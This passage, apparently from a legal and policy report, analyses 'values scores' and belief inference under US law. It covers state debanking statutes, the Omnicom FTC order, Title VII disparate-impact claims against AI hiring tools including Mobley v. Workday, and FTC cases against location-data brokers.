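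Florida and Tennessee have gone further, with laws that come closer than any others in the country to naming values scores directly. Florida's 2023 statute forbids financial institutions to deny or cancel services because of a person's religion or political opinions, speech or affiliations. It separately forbids "any rating, scoring, analysis, tabulation, or action that considers a social credit score". The law defines that phrase only by listing factors that such a score might use, including political opinion, religion, gun ownership, fossil fuel production, and failure to meet environmental or diversity standards. Tennessee's 2024 law uses nearly the same wording but applies only to banks with more than $100 billion in assets.

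Most of the listed factors reflect conservative complaints about banks, but the ban on using political opinion would protect a climate campaigner as well as a gun dealer. The word "considers" also covers factors with little weight. If a Florida bank had a model grade loan applicants' posts for "community values", it would be considering the grade even if the grade counted for only 2% of the final decision.

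The banks' best objection is to a different clause, which requires quantitative, impartial and risk-based standards. Loan officers have always made some judgements that can't be reduced to numbers, such as whether a borrower's business plan is realistic, and the clause could make those judgements legally risky. Nationally chartered banks can also argue that federal banking law overrides the state statutes. Under *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), that depends on whether a state law significantly interferes with a national bank's powers, which courts would have to decide for these laws in particular. A Florida customer who suspects political discrimination can complain to the state's Office of Financial Regulation, which is a more realistic first step than a lawsuit.

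On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking", meaning the restriction of services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business that the bank disfavours for political reasons. The order required regulators to stop criticising banks over "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will embarrass the bank, and to look for institutions that had turned customers away unlawfully. In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a rule to put the first requirement into effect. The rule would forbid regulators to press banks to drop customers over their views.

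In December 2025 the OCC published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to whole industries, including oil and gas, coal, firearms and tobacco. These findings concern policies towards types of business and provide little evidence about whether any bank graded individuals by opinion. The executive order also gives customers no right to sue, so a person whose bank scored her politics would still need a state law or a regulator willing to take up her case.

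### Advertising and the Omnicom order

Advertisers also use values scores, though usually to rate publishers rather than people. Agencies keep lists of websites that they consider unsafe for their clients' brands, and conservative publishers have long complained that these lists penalise their views. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, acted on that complaint in 2025, when the advertising group Omnicom wanted to buy its rival Interpublic (IPG) for about $13.5 billion. The FTC argued that the merger would make it easier for the remaining big agencies to coordinate, including on which publishers to deny advertising.

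In September 2025, the FTC finalized a consent order with the advertising agency Omnicom. The order bars Omnicom from directing advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoints, whether by agreement with others or through its own lists. Individual clients can still tell Omnicom where they want their own advertisements to appear. Because Omnicom settled, no court decided whether a viewpoint boycott breaks competition law, and the order does not bind other agencies.

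Critics say such an order burdens protected association. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who boycotted white merchants to demand civil rights. An advertiser that refuses to pay for content it finds hateful can argue that it is doing something similar, even if it acts with others. The FTC's best reply is *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), in which the Court refused to protect lawyers who had stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. Those lawyers wanted money for themselves, while advertisers who avoid a website because of its politics usually don't gain in that way. *Claiborne* therefore seems the closer case, at least where the boycott has no effect on prices.

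NewsGuard, which scores news sites for reliability, sued the FTC over the order in February 2026. It argues that the final order, which also restricts Omnicom's use of outside ratings of journalistic standards, was meant to cut NewsGuard off from customers because the government dislikes its scores. NewsGuard can rely on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not pressure private companies into punishing someone else's speech. The FTC can answer that Omnicom accepted the terms voluntarily and that a merger condition is an ordinary remedy.

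The suit matters more than the order to vendors of values scores. If NewsGuard wins, they will have a better argument that the government cannot suppress a published rating because of the opinions behind it.

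## Neutral scores with unequal effects

A values score that nobody meant to be discriminatory can still violate Title VII through its disparate impact, under a rule dating from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A North Carolina electricity company required a high-school education or a passing mark on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. Both requirements kept out far more Black applicants than white ones, and neither was closely related to how well people did the work. The Supreme Court held that the company's lack of discriminatory intent did not make the requirements lawful. According to FindLaw's summary of the ruling, a hiring test should measure a person's ability to do the specific job.

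Congress wrote the disparate-impact rule into Title VII in 1991. The rule covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not political belief. A score that rejects twice as many conservatives as socialists is therefore not grounds for a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, unless the rejected people also share a religion.

### The steps of a claim

The applicant first identifies a particular employment practice that causes the unequal result. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected figures showing only that white workers held most of the good jobs at an Alaskan salmon cannery. The workers who sued had to say which hiring practice produced the gap.

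Identifying the practice that caused an unequal effect can be difficult with a values score, because an applicant rarely knows whether it was the essay, the posts, one of the values or the cut-off. Title VII allows a court to treat the whole decision process as one practice if she shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. The logistics company records points for each of its five values, so a court would probably expect her to single out availability, and she would need the company's records to do it. A tool that returns only a total is easier to challenge as a whole.

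Using a vague criterion does not exempt an employer from disparate-impact law. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that this law covers supervisors' subjective judgements as well as written tests. A model's rating of somebody's "fit" should be open to challenge on the same basis.

Once the applicant has shown the effect, the employer must prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The logistics company would say that it moves parcels seven days a week. She would answer that it needs enough drivers on Saturdays but doesn't need every driver to work then.

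If the employer proves its case, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller effect on her group. She could propose dropping availability from the score and asking about schedules after the job offer. With 14 points on each of the other four values, she would have 56 out of 80, above the equivalent cut-off of 48. The burden of this alternative on the employer depends on the size of the depot, as in an accommodation claim.

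An employer also cannot defend a screening test by showing that its final hiring figures look balanced. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state required candidates for promotion to pass a written test, then promoted a good share of the Black candidates who passed. The Court held that those who had failed could still sue. By the same reasoning, recruiting Sabbath observers through another channel would not protect the company from claims by those its cut-off removed.

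A successful applicant can get back pay and an order requiring the employer to change the practice or hire her, but not punitive damages or damages for distress, which Title VII reserves for intentional discrimination.

### Counting who passes

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the logistics company. Of the 120 who keep a Sabbath, 36 (30%) reach the passing score of 60. Of the other 880, 396 (45%) pass. The impact ratio is one group's pass rate divided by the highest group's pass rate, which here is 0.30 ÷ 0.45 = 0.67.

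Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a disparate impact. This four-fifths rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), which the EEOC and three other agencies adopted in 1978. To meet it, the company would have needed 44 Sabbath observers to pass instead of 36.

The ratio alone doesn't show whether the gap could be luck. For that, statisticians divide the gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

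z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the overall pass rate, 0.432. The standard error is about 0.048, so z is 0.15 ÷ 0.048, or about 3.1. If Sabbath observance made no difference, a gap this large would occur about twice in a thousand hiring rounds. Courts usually look for a z of at least two or three.

The other rows below change the number of applicants or the size of the gap.

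| Applicants | Sabbath observers who pass | Others who pass | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at one company | 36 of 120 (30%) | 396 of 880 (45%) | 0.67 | 3.1 |
| 100 at one company | 4 of 12 (33%) | 40 of 88 (45%) | 0.73 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 across ten such companies | 40 of 120 (33%) | 400 of 880 (45%) | 0.73 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 at one company | 480 of 1,200 (40%) | 3,960 of 8,800 (45%) | 0.89 | 3.3 |

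With 100 applicants, the company fails the four-fifths rule, but the evidence is very weak. If one more Sabbath observer had passed in place of someone else, the ratio would have been 0.94. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, the agencies' commentary, says such numbers do not justify enforcement unless the pattern continues over time.

With 10,000 applicants the opposite happens, and the company satisfies the rule although chance is a very poor explanation for the gap. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* showed both kinds of error mathematically soon after the rule appeared. In the small example, a group of 12 with the same true pass rate as everyone else would fall below four-fifths more than a quarter of the time. An auditor should report the ratio, z and the raw counts together.

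A lenient cut-off can also hide unequal effects. The EEOC commentary gives the example of an arrest-record check that 90% of Hispanic applicants and 96% of other white applicants would pass. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and the agencies would treat that as a disparate impact. A company that uses a values score only to remove the bottom few per cent should compare rejection rates as well as pass rates.

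The ten-company row matters most for small religions. The Guidelines allow agencies to consider how a procedure performed over a longer period, or at other employers that used it in the same way. A vendor's records may show a pattern that no single customer could see. If its customers wrote different values statements, the vendor can reasonably object that they were not using the same test. The objection is weak if the vendor supplied a standard list.

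### Why religious cases are rare

The Uniform Guidelines refer throughout to "race, sex, or ethnic group", a phrase that the EEOC commentary explains is shorthand and includes religion. The EEOC's religion guidelines, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), also apply to religion the principles that courts developed for race and sex. But the Uniform Guidelines require employers to keep records only by sex and by certain racial and ethnic groups, so an employer could follow the record-keeping rules fully without knowing how its Muslim applicants fared.

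Lack of data is probably the main reason so few people bring these claims over religion. Employers seldom record an applicant's faith, since asking about it before a job offer invites a claim of intentional discrimination. The US census doesn't collect data on religion either, so a real applicant would almost never have the figures in the table. Her lawyer could sort the essays by whether they mention a Sabbath, but people who mention it are not necessarily typical of people who keep it. The agencies also expect an annual impact calculation only for groups that make up at least 2% of the local labour force or the applicants, which excludes Muslims, Sikhs and Seventh-day Adventists in most of the country.

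Accommodation claims can address many of the same harms as disparate impact claims and are easier to bring. A single Sabbath observer can bring one without statistics, and she can also recover damages for distress. A lawyer who could bring either claim would normally lead with accommodation.

Disparate impact is still useful in two situations. The first is the problem *Abercrombie* left open, where only software has read the essay. A disparate-impact claim needs no motive, so the company's ignorance does not matter. The second is a score that penalises a group without conflicting with any religious practice. If a model gives Pentecostal applicants low marks for "professional tone" because they write about blessings and callings, there is no work rule from which the company could excuse them.

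Title VII forbids an employer that discovers such a gap from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by religion, so the logistics company cannot give Sabbath observers five extra points. It also cannot safely discard the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed the others, and the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against those who passed, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit. The better course is to change the rubric for everyone before the next round of hiring.

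### Does "values fit" predict good work?

The Guidelines require evidence of a selection procedure's validity only if the procedure has a disparate impact. They accept three kinds of evidence, and a values score would be hard to validate with any of them.

A criterion-related study compares scores with later job performance. The logistics company's personnel files are not enough for such a study, because every driver it hired scored at least 60 and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. The company would have to score applicants for several months, hide the scores from whoever does the hiring, and then compare them with late deliveries, damaged parcels, absences and complaints. The measure of performance must also be independent of what is being tested. If supervisors rate how well each driver "lives our values", a correlation may show only that the model gives high scores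 to the kind of people the supervisors like.

In a 2006 meta-analysis in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, Winfred Arthur and colleagues estimated the correlation between job performance and a person's fit with an organisation at about 0.15. A correlation that size accounts for about 2% of the variation in performance, and the company's study would need roughly 350 drivers to have a good chance of detecting it. The correlation with staying in the job was somewhat stronger, about 0.24, so an employer might do better to argue that fit reduces turnover. The studies they analysed did not test language models grading essays, and a model could do better or worse.

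A test has content validity if it samples the work done in the job, as a typing test does for a typist. Writing an essay about values is not part of a driver's job. The case for content validity is stronger for availability than for the other four values, because drivers do have to work on Saturdays, at least those whom the company cannot schedule around.

To establish construct validity, the employer has to show that the procedure measures an identifiable trait, such as conscientiousness, and that the trait matters in the job. It would need to show that the model isn't rewarding fluent English or familiar phrases. It would also need to repeat at least part of this validation whenever the vendor changed the underlying model, because the earlier evidence would be about a different model.

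Under the Guidelines, ranking applicants requires stronger evidence than screening them. A study that justifies a pass mark may not justify preferring an applicant with 82 points to one with 79. An employer should also test each value separately, because the total might predict performance only through the points for honesty, while the points for availability cause the religious disparity without improving the prediction.

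### The federal retreat

Under President Biden, the EEOC (2023) published guidance on applying the disparate-impact rules to AI hiring tools. The guidance had no legal force, but in it the agency warned employers that they could be responsible for tools a vendor had built. The agency took it off its website in January 2025, within days of the change of administration.

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". The order aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. According to Epstein Becker Green, the agency justified the decision partly by calling intentional discrimination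 more egregious. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democratic appointee, objected to the agency's new enforcement plan and pointed to the "inherent biases" that AI hiring tools can contain.

In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the agency's rules were constitutional. T. Elliot Gaiser, who heads the department's Office of Legal Counsel, replied on 9 June that they were not, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The EEOC's July agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the interpretive part of the Uniform Guidelines, effective in January 2027. In the latest reported step, the agency sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC does not appear to have issued the final rule by early December. A separate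 proposal to end the record-keeping duties is at an earlier stage.

In October the agency also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). In December it voted 2–1 to stop collecting the workforce data it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination (Hsu 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). That data never covered religion, so religious claimants lose less from the change than others do.

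None of these steps repeals Title VII. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that the statute itself contains both the claim and the employer's defence, and private plaintiffs can still bring the claim. The firm argues that rescission could even hurt employers, because they would lose an officially approved way of proving that a test is job-related. Destroying validation records would be a mistake, since a court might still treat the old validation standards as persuasive.

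The retreat mainly means that a rejected applicant will have to pay for her own investigation. She must still file a charge with the EEOC before suing, even though the agency will probably close it without investigating. Once it sends her a notice of her right to sue, she has 90 days to go to court.

### How good is the Justice Department's argument?

Gaiser worries that employers who fear a lawsuit over unequal results will hire by race to avoid one. His main example is New Haven's behaviour in *Ricci*. He concludes that disparate-impact law is constitutional only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, and he reads three limits into it. An employer's practice need only be a rational way of serving a valid business purpose. The applicant must prove that the particular practice caused the unequal results. She must also identify an alternative that works equally well at no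 greater cost.

The limit on business necessity is the hardest to reconcile with Title VII. *Wards Cove* had left the burden of persuasion with workers, and Congress amended the statute in 1991 to move it to employers. Gaiser acknowledges the amendment but treats aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures as presumptively job-related, even though the employer in *Griggs* used an aptitude test and lost. That presumption would undo much of the 1991 change.

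Gaiser may still win in the end. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court reinterpreted a part of the Voting Rights Act that refers to discriminatory results, and now requires a strong inference of intentional discrimination. He relies heavily on that decision, and employers will too.

His constitutional argument is weaker for religion than for race. Most employers don't know their applicants' religions, so they could hardly hire by religious quota. Title VII also already requires employers to consider religious practice, because they have a duty to accommodate it. But a court is unlikely to give "business necessity" one meaning for race and another for religion, so if his reading prevails, it will probably apply to religious claims too.

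Under that reading, the logistics company could probably defend scoring drivers on availability, because a business that delivers every day has a rational reason to want drivers who can work any day. It would have more trouble defending a model that lowered people's scores for using religious vocabulary. The Office of Legal Counsel would still allow liability for arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job, and it accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination.

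### Loans and tenancies

The retreat has gone further in lending. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule, effective 21 July, that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If a bank graded loan applicants' posts for "community values" and the model gave Muslims lower marks, the regulation would no longer support a claim based on the unequal results alone. The Act still forbids the bank to discriminate intentionally by religion, including through a proxy.

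A borrower could argue that the Act itself covers disparate impact, whatever the regulation says. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. Some lower courts have allowed disparate-impact claims under the Act, and Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it expanded the Act in 1976. But the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" religion and, unlike Title VII, has no wording about effects. The Bureau's reading of the text seems at least as good as the borrower's, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

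Tenants are in a stronger position. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act, which also protects religion, allows disparate-impact claims. No agency can undo that holding by changing its own rules. However, the Court required tenants to prove that a specific policy caused the disparity, and it allowed landlords to explain the interest the policy serves.

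In 2023, in *Louis v. SafeRent*, a federal judge in Massachusetts let Black and Hispanic renters with housing vouchers use the Act to challenge a tenant-screening score. SafeRent settled the following year for about $2.3 million. A landlord who bought a score for "respect for community standards" would have to explain how it related to paying rent or looking after a flat.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's suit against Workday, filed in California in 2023, is the main test of disparate-impact law against AI hiring software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's screening tools, and none hired him. Because Workday was neither his employer nor a prospective employer, he first had to show that he could sue a software company.

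In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected Derek Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that the company recruited candidates for employers, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But Title VII's definition of an employer includes an employer's agent, and Lin found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. She distinguished Workday's software from spreadsheets and email, to which employers don't delegate such decisions.

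A vendor of values scores could argue that, like a spreadsheet maker, it supplies a tool and decides nothing, provided the customer writes the rubric, sets the cut-off and only rents the model. The argument gets weaker as the vendor does more, for example by supplying the list of values or recommending whom to reject. Even when the customer writes the rubric, the vendor has built the software that interprets it.

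In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide collective action under the federal age-discrimination statute. Workday had suggested that hundreds of millions of people might qualify. People of Color in Tech (2026) quotes her reasoning that the applicants were "alike in the central way that matters", because the same allegedly discriminatory recommendations had disadvantaged them all. If that approach lasts, it will help small religious groups, whose members are scattered across many employers.

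Workday then argued that the age statute does not protect job applicants under a disparate-impact theory. Lin disagreed in March 2026, as HR Dive reports, but she also dismissed some of the California claims and let the plaintiffs amend them. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the order changed much less than the news coverage implied. The age claims also have an advantage because Gaiser's opinion expressly does not address age discrimination.

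The amended California claims survived Workday's motion on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Judge Lin applied California's discrimination statute because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there, even though some plaintiffs lived and applied for jobs in other states. Workday's liability under that statute does not depend on whether its customers are liable. A California vendor could face the same argument if its values score screens out a Sabbath observer in Texas.

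Lin also allowed a disability claim based on proxies. The plaintiff alleges that the software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave and screen people out on that basis. Someone might make a similar claim about a two-year gap for missionary service or repeated unavailability on Saturdays, but the ruling concerned only whether the plaintiff could plead her theory. She still has to show that the software infers illness and screens people out for it. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday denies the allegations and told Reuters that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

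The case covers race, sex, age and disability, but not religion, and a rejected Sabbath observer may not be able to add a religious claim. In the June order, Lin dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's claim because earlier versions of the complaint had alleged racial discrimination only against Black applicants. Maatman and colleagues note that the plaintiff had never asked permission to add her claim. Someone with a religious claim against a screening vendor would do better to file a separate charge and lawsuit.

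## Buying and inferring data about people's beliefs

A company that scores applicants can also buy information about them from data brokers, which trade in personal information about people they have never dealt with. Some brokers sell records of where phones have been, and regular visits to a mosque or a union hall reveal a lot about the owner's beliefs. The FTC has used its power to stop unfair practices to bring cases against three such brokers, Gravy Analytics, Mobilewalla and Kochava. The complaints against Gravy and Mobilewalla show how brokers produce labels for people's beliefs, though they do not allege that either company sold such labels to employers for hiring. The three cases are the best guide to when selling these labels is illegal.

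### From a church visit to a label

The process starts with an ordinary phone app that records its user's location. The app's owner passes the location on with the phone's advertising identifier, a code that Apple's or Google's software assigns to each device so that advertisers can recognise it. Gravy bought this data from other suppliers. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against the company, Gravy claimed to process over 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices, and wanted each signal to be accurate to about a metre.

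Next, the broker draws a geofence, a virtual boundary around a place, and its software lists every device that was inside during a chosen period. For one customer, Gravy geofenced particular churches and supplied the identifiers of churchgoers' phones, along with the church and date of each visit. It also sorted the phones by how often their owners attended.

Data brokers sell lists of devices whose owners supposedly share a trait, called "audience segments". The broker Gravy offered more than 1,100, including "Likely Republican Voter" and "Likely Democrat Voter". It put people in the Republican segment if they attended Republican events or went to venues associated with conservative topics. A journalist or caterer working at those events could presumably get the same label. Customers could also ask for every segment attached to one device. Gravy told them that its data could reveal people's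 "values, interests, [and] lifestyles", which is very close to offering a values score.

An advertising identifier is easy to connect to a name. A phone's location at night usually reveals its owner's home address, and some data brokers sell services that match identifiers to names and emails. The FTC cites the case of a Catholic priest who had to resign after a group used phone data to identify him as a visitor to places associated with gay people.

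Mobilewalla got much of its data from advertising auctions. When an app has space for an advertisement, an exchange sends the phone's identifier, and often its location, to companies that might bid. The FTC's *Complaint* against Mobilewalla alleges that the company kept this information even when it lost the auction, which the exchanges' terms prohibited. Between January 2018 and June 2020, it collected over 500 million identifiers paired with precise locations, according to the FTC.

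Mobilewalla helped clients target Hispanic churchgoers. It also geofenced political rallies after they had taken place, and advertised that it could tell whether someone had attended a rally in the past five years. For a report on people who protested against the killing of George Floyd, it guessed their race from their places of worship. An employee explained that visits to Hindu temples made someone "highly likely to be Hindu/Indian". In the allegation closest to hiring, Mobilewalla geofenced certain healthcare centres and employees' homes for a client that wanted to poach nurses.

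### Applying the unfairness test

Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC applied this test separately to selling sensitive location data, collecting it without verifying consent, and sorting people by sensitive traits.

The claim about selling is the strongest. The FTC argued that revealing someone's visits to a church or clinic is an injury in itself and exposes the person to discrimination and violence. People cannot avoid the injury because they have never heard of the broker. The broker could prevent it at reasonable cost by removing sensitive places from its data.

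A federal judge in Idaho has partly endorsed this reasoning. In 2023 he dismissed the FTC's first complaint against Kochava but accepted that an invasion of privacy can be an injury under the Act. In February 2024 he let an amended complaint proceed, holding that the FTC did not have to show that anyone had used Kochava's own data to hurt people, because harm from similar data made injury likely. He decided only that the FTC had alleged enough to continue, and the case settled before trial.

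The reliability of a broker's claim that people consented depends on how carefully the broker checked its suppliers. Gravy kept buying from suppliers that gave vague answers or no answers about consent. One supplier's app asked for location access under the words "Let's get you some cash" and said it would find nearby shops and offers, but did not mention data brokers. Some of Mobilewalla's suppliers collected data from thousands of apps, but Mobilewalla typically checked the notices in three to five of them, and only once. A company that buys belief data should therefore ask to see the consent screens, because a supplier's promise that it obeys the law is weak evidence of consent.

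### Is sorting people by belief unfair in itself?

The commissioners disagreed most about the third claim. Andrew Ferguson, then one of two Republicans on the five-member commission, supported the claims about sale and consent in both cases. But in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he rejected the claims that the companies had acted unfairly by categorising people according to sensitive characteristics and selling the categories. In his view, the law restricts how a company obtains personal data but not what it concludes from data it obtained lawfully.

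Ferguson compared data brokers to private investigators. An investigator may follow a man along public streets, watch him enter a church or a party meeting, infer his religion or politics, and sell that conclusion to a client, but may not hide a camera in the church. Ferguson thought the same distinction should apply to phone data, and that whether a broker had obtained the data properly should depend on the user's consent.

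Ferguson also objected that the FTC had no objective way to decide which traits were sensitive. The complaints treated attending a protest as sensitive, though people do it to be seen, but left out gun ownership, which many owners keep private. He called the result "arbitrary or political decision making". This criticism is hard to answer because the FTC Act does not list sensitive traits, and a commission with different politics could choose different ones.

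The comparison with investigators is less convincing. An investigator can follow only a few people and cannot follow them into the past, whereas Gravy offered at least three years of history. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a phone's location history, even though a person's movements are often visible to others. *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2024) points out that the records in *Carpenter* located a phone only to within an area of at least an eighth of a square mile, far less precisely than Gravy's data did. *Carpenter* restricts the government, not brokers, but it suggests that tracking people by phone differs from watching them in the street.

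The other Republican, Melissa Holyoak, took a position between Ferguson's and the majority's. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed that Gravy's sale of segments based on religion, politics and health was unfair because it revealed those things to buyers without people's consent. But she did not accept that using or categorising sensitive data is always unlawful. For example, an advertiser could use a list of women with breast cancer to tell them about a proven treatment.

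On the same day, Holyoak voted against the whole Mobilewalla case. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), she wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically unfair" about categorisation, and that any injury comes from a later step such as disclosure. In *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), Khan replied that Mobilewalla had sold its segments just as Gravy had, so Holyoak should have supported both claims. Khan is right about the facts. However, the injury in the Mobilewalla claim is attributed to the categorisation, while the Gravy claim concerns the sale of inferences, so Holyoak's votes are less inconsistent than they look.

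Four of the five commissioners supported the claim against Gravy about selling belief labels, but only three supported the broader version against Mobilewalla. In practice, Ferguson is closer to the majority than his language suggests. He would require consent for selling a conclusion just as for selling the data behind it, so a churchgoer segment built from data obtained without consent would be illegal on his view too. The disagreement matters most for information that a company obtained lawfully, which may include an applicant's public posts.

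Ferguson noted that inferring someone's race from lawfully obtained data does not violate the FTC Act, but that using the inference to make an employment or housing decision might violate civil rights law. The same reasoning applies to religion.

Ferguson became the FTC's chairman in January 2025. President Trump removed the two remaining Democratic commissioners that March, and Holyoak later resigned, leaving two of the five seats filled, according to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026). The agency is unlikely to bring a case based on categorisation alone while Ferguson's view prevails.

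### What Gravy and Mobilewalla must stop doing

Gravy and Mobilewalla settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC (2025) made the Gravy order final in January 2025 and approved the final Mobilewalla order by four votes to one. Each violation of an order can cost a company up to $51,744. The orders bind only the named companies, their successors and people acting with them. If another broker sells a list of churchgoers, the FTC has to bring a new case and prove that the practice is unfair.

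The FTC's *Decision and Order* for Gravy, as proposed in December 2024, bars the company from selling or using location data associated with religious organisations, union offices, medical facilities and several other kinds of place, with narrow exceptions. Gravy must also take steps to stop itself and its customers from linking phones to political protests. It must have a record of consent for any location data it handles, and must delete old data, along with the audience segments built from it, unless it can show that people consented or can make the data anonymous or non-sensitive.

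The order protects political belief less strongly than religion. It mentions demonstrations, marches and protests, but a party fundraising dinner is not obviously any of these. The consent rule is probably the main safeguard against a "Likely Republican Voter" segment built from attendance at such dinners.

The Gravy order permits the company to convert sensitive location data into non-location data, without defining "convert". Gravy could argue that the label "attends church weekly" is allowed because it contains no location. The FTC would reply that this defeats the purpose of the ban. The FTC's *Decision and Order* for Mobilewalla avoids the problem by defining conversion as making the data anonymous. It also lists political demonstrations among the sensitive places and bars Mobilewalla from keeping data it gets from advertising auctions for any purpose other than taking part in them.

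### The Kochava settlement

The FTC sued Kochava in August 2022 and filed a settlement with it on 4 May 2026. The agency had accused the company of linking precise locations to names, home addresses and phone numbers, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026). Both remaining commissioners approved the terms, according to PPC Land's *FTC closes Kochava location data case with strict consent rules* (2026).

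The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars Kochava and its subsidiary from selling or disclosing location data from places of worship, except to provide a service that a person requested and expressly agreed to. Its list of sensitive places is shorter than in the earlier orders and omits union offices and political protests. The order lasts ten years, half as long as Gravy's.

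| Practice | Gravy Analytics | Mobilewalla | Kochava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling location data from places of worship | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Using that data in its own products | Banned | Banned | Allowed with confirmed consent |
| Linking phones to political protests | The company must try to prevent it | The company may not sell or use the data | No specific rule |
| Keeping old data collected without consent | Delete it and any segments, or make it anonymous or non-sensitive | Delete it and anything built from it | Make it anonymous or non-sensitive |

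In *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement* (Yale Journal on Regulation), three former federal officials criticise the order for not banning the use of data. They argue that a broker can harm people without selling their data, for instance by classifying them internally to decide which prices or offers they see. They also object that the order sets no real limit on how long Kochava may keep data.

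Their criticism is fair but somewhat overstated. The order separately forbids Kochava to use suppliers' location data unless it has confirmed that people consented, so it cannot freely build belief profiles from the kind of data that led to the lawsuit. The gap matters when someone has consented to location tracking in general terms, because Kochava might then calculate a religiosity score from her church visits and argue that it was selling a score and not her location. IAPP's *Kochava is not enough* is milder about the settlement than the former officials are, describing its terms as broadly in line with the 2024 cases. Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) treats the settlement as evidence that location data collected without adequate consent is still an enforcement priority.

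### State privacy law

Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its proposed rule on data brokers in 2025. State law has therefore become more important, and California's goes furthest.

California's Delete Act of 2023 requires data brokers to register with the state's privacy agency every year. In January 2026 the agency fined Datamasters, a Texas company, $45,000 for failing to register and ordered it to stop selling Californians' personal information. Datamasters had sold lists of people sorted by illness, perceived race and political views. Because the offence was the failure to register, the case does not establish that selling lists of people sorted by political views is illegal.

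The Act also created a system that has let Californians send one deletion request to every registered broker since January 2026. They can include their phone's advertising identifier in the request. Since August, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days and delete the matching data, including inferences. The system does not cover many public records, such as voter files, and it does not require employers to delete data they have already bought. A request is therefore more likely to keep an applicant's church attendance out of a values score if she sends it before she applies.

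The California Consumer Privacy Act treats religious and philosophical beliefs, union membership and precise location as sensitive, and lets people tell a business to limit its use of such data. This right applies only to data used to infer characteristics about a person, which is the purpose of a values score. The statute covers job applicants, but only at larger businesses and certain others that trade heavily in data. It excludes much publicly available information, but California's attorney general said in 2022 that an inference used to build a profile of someone is personal information even if it came from public sources.

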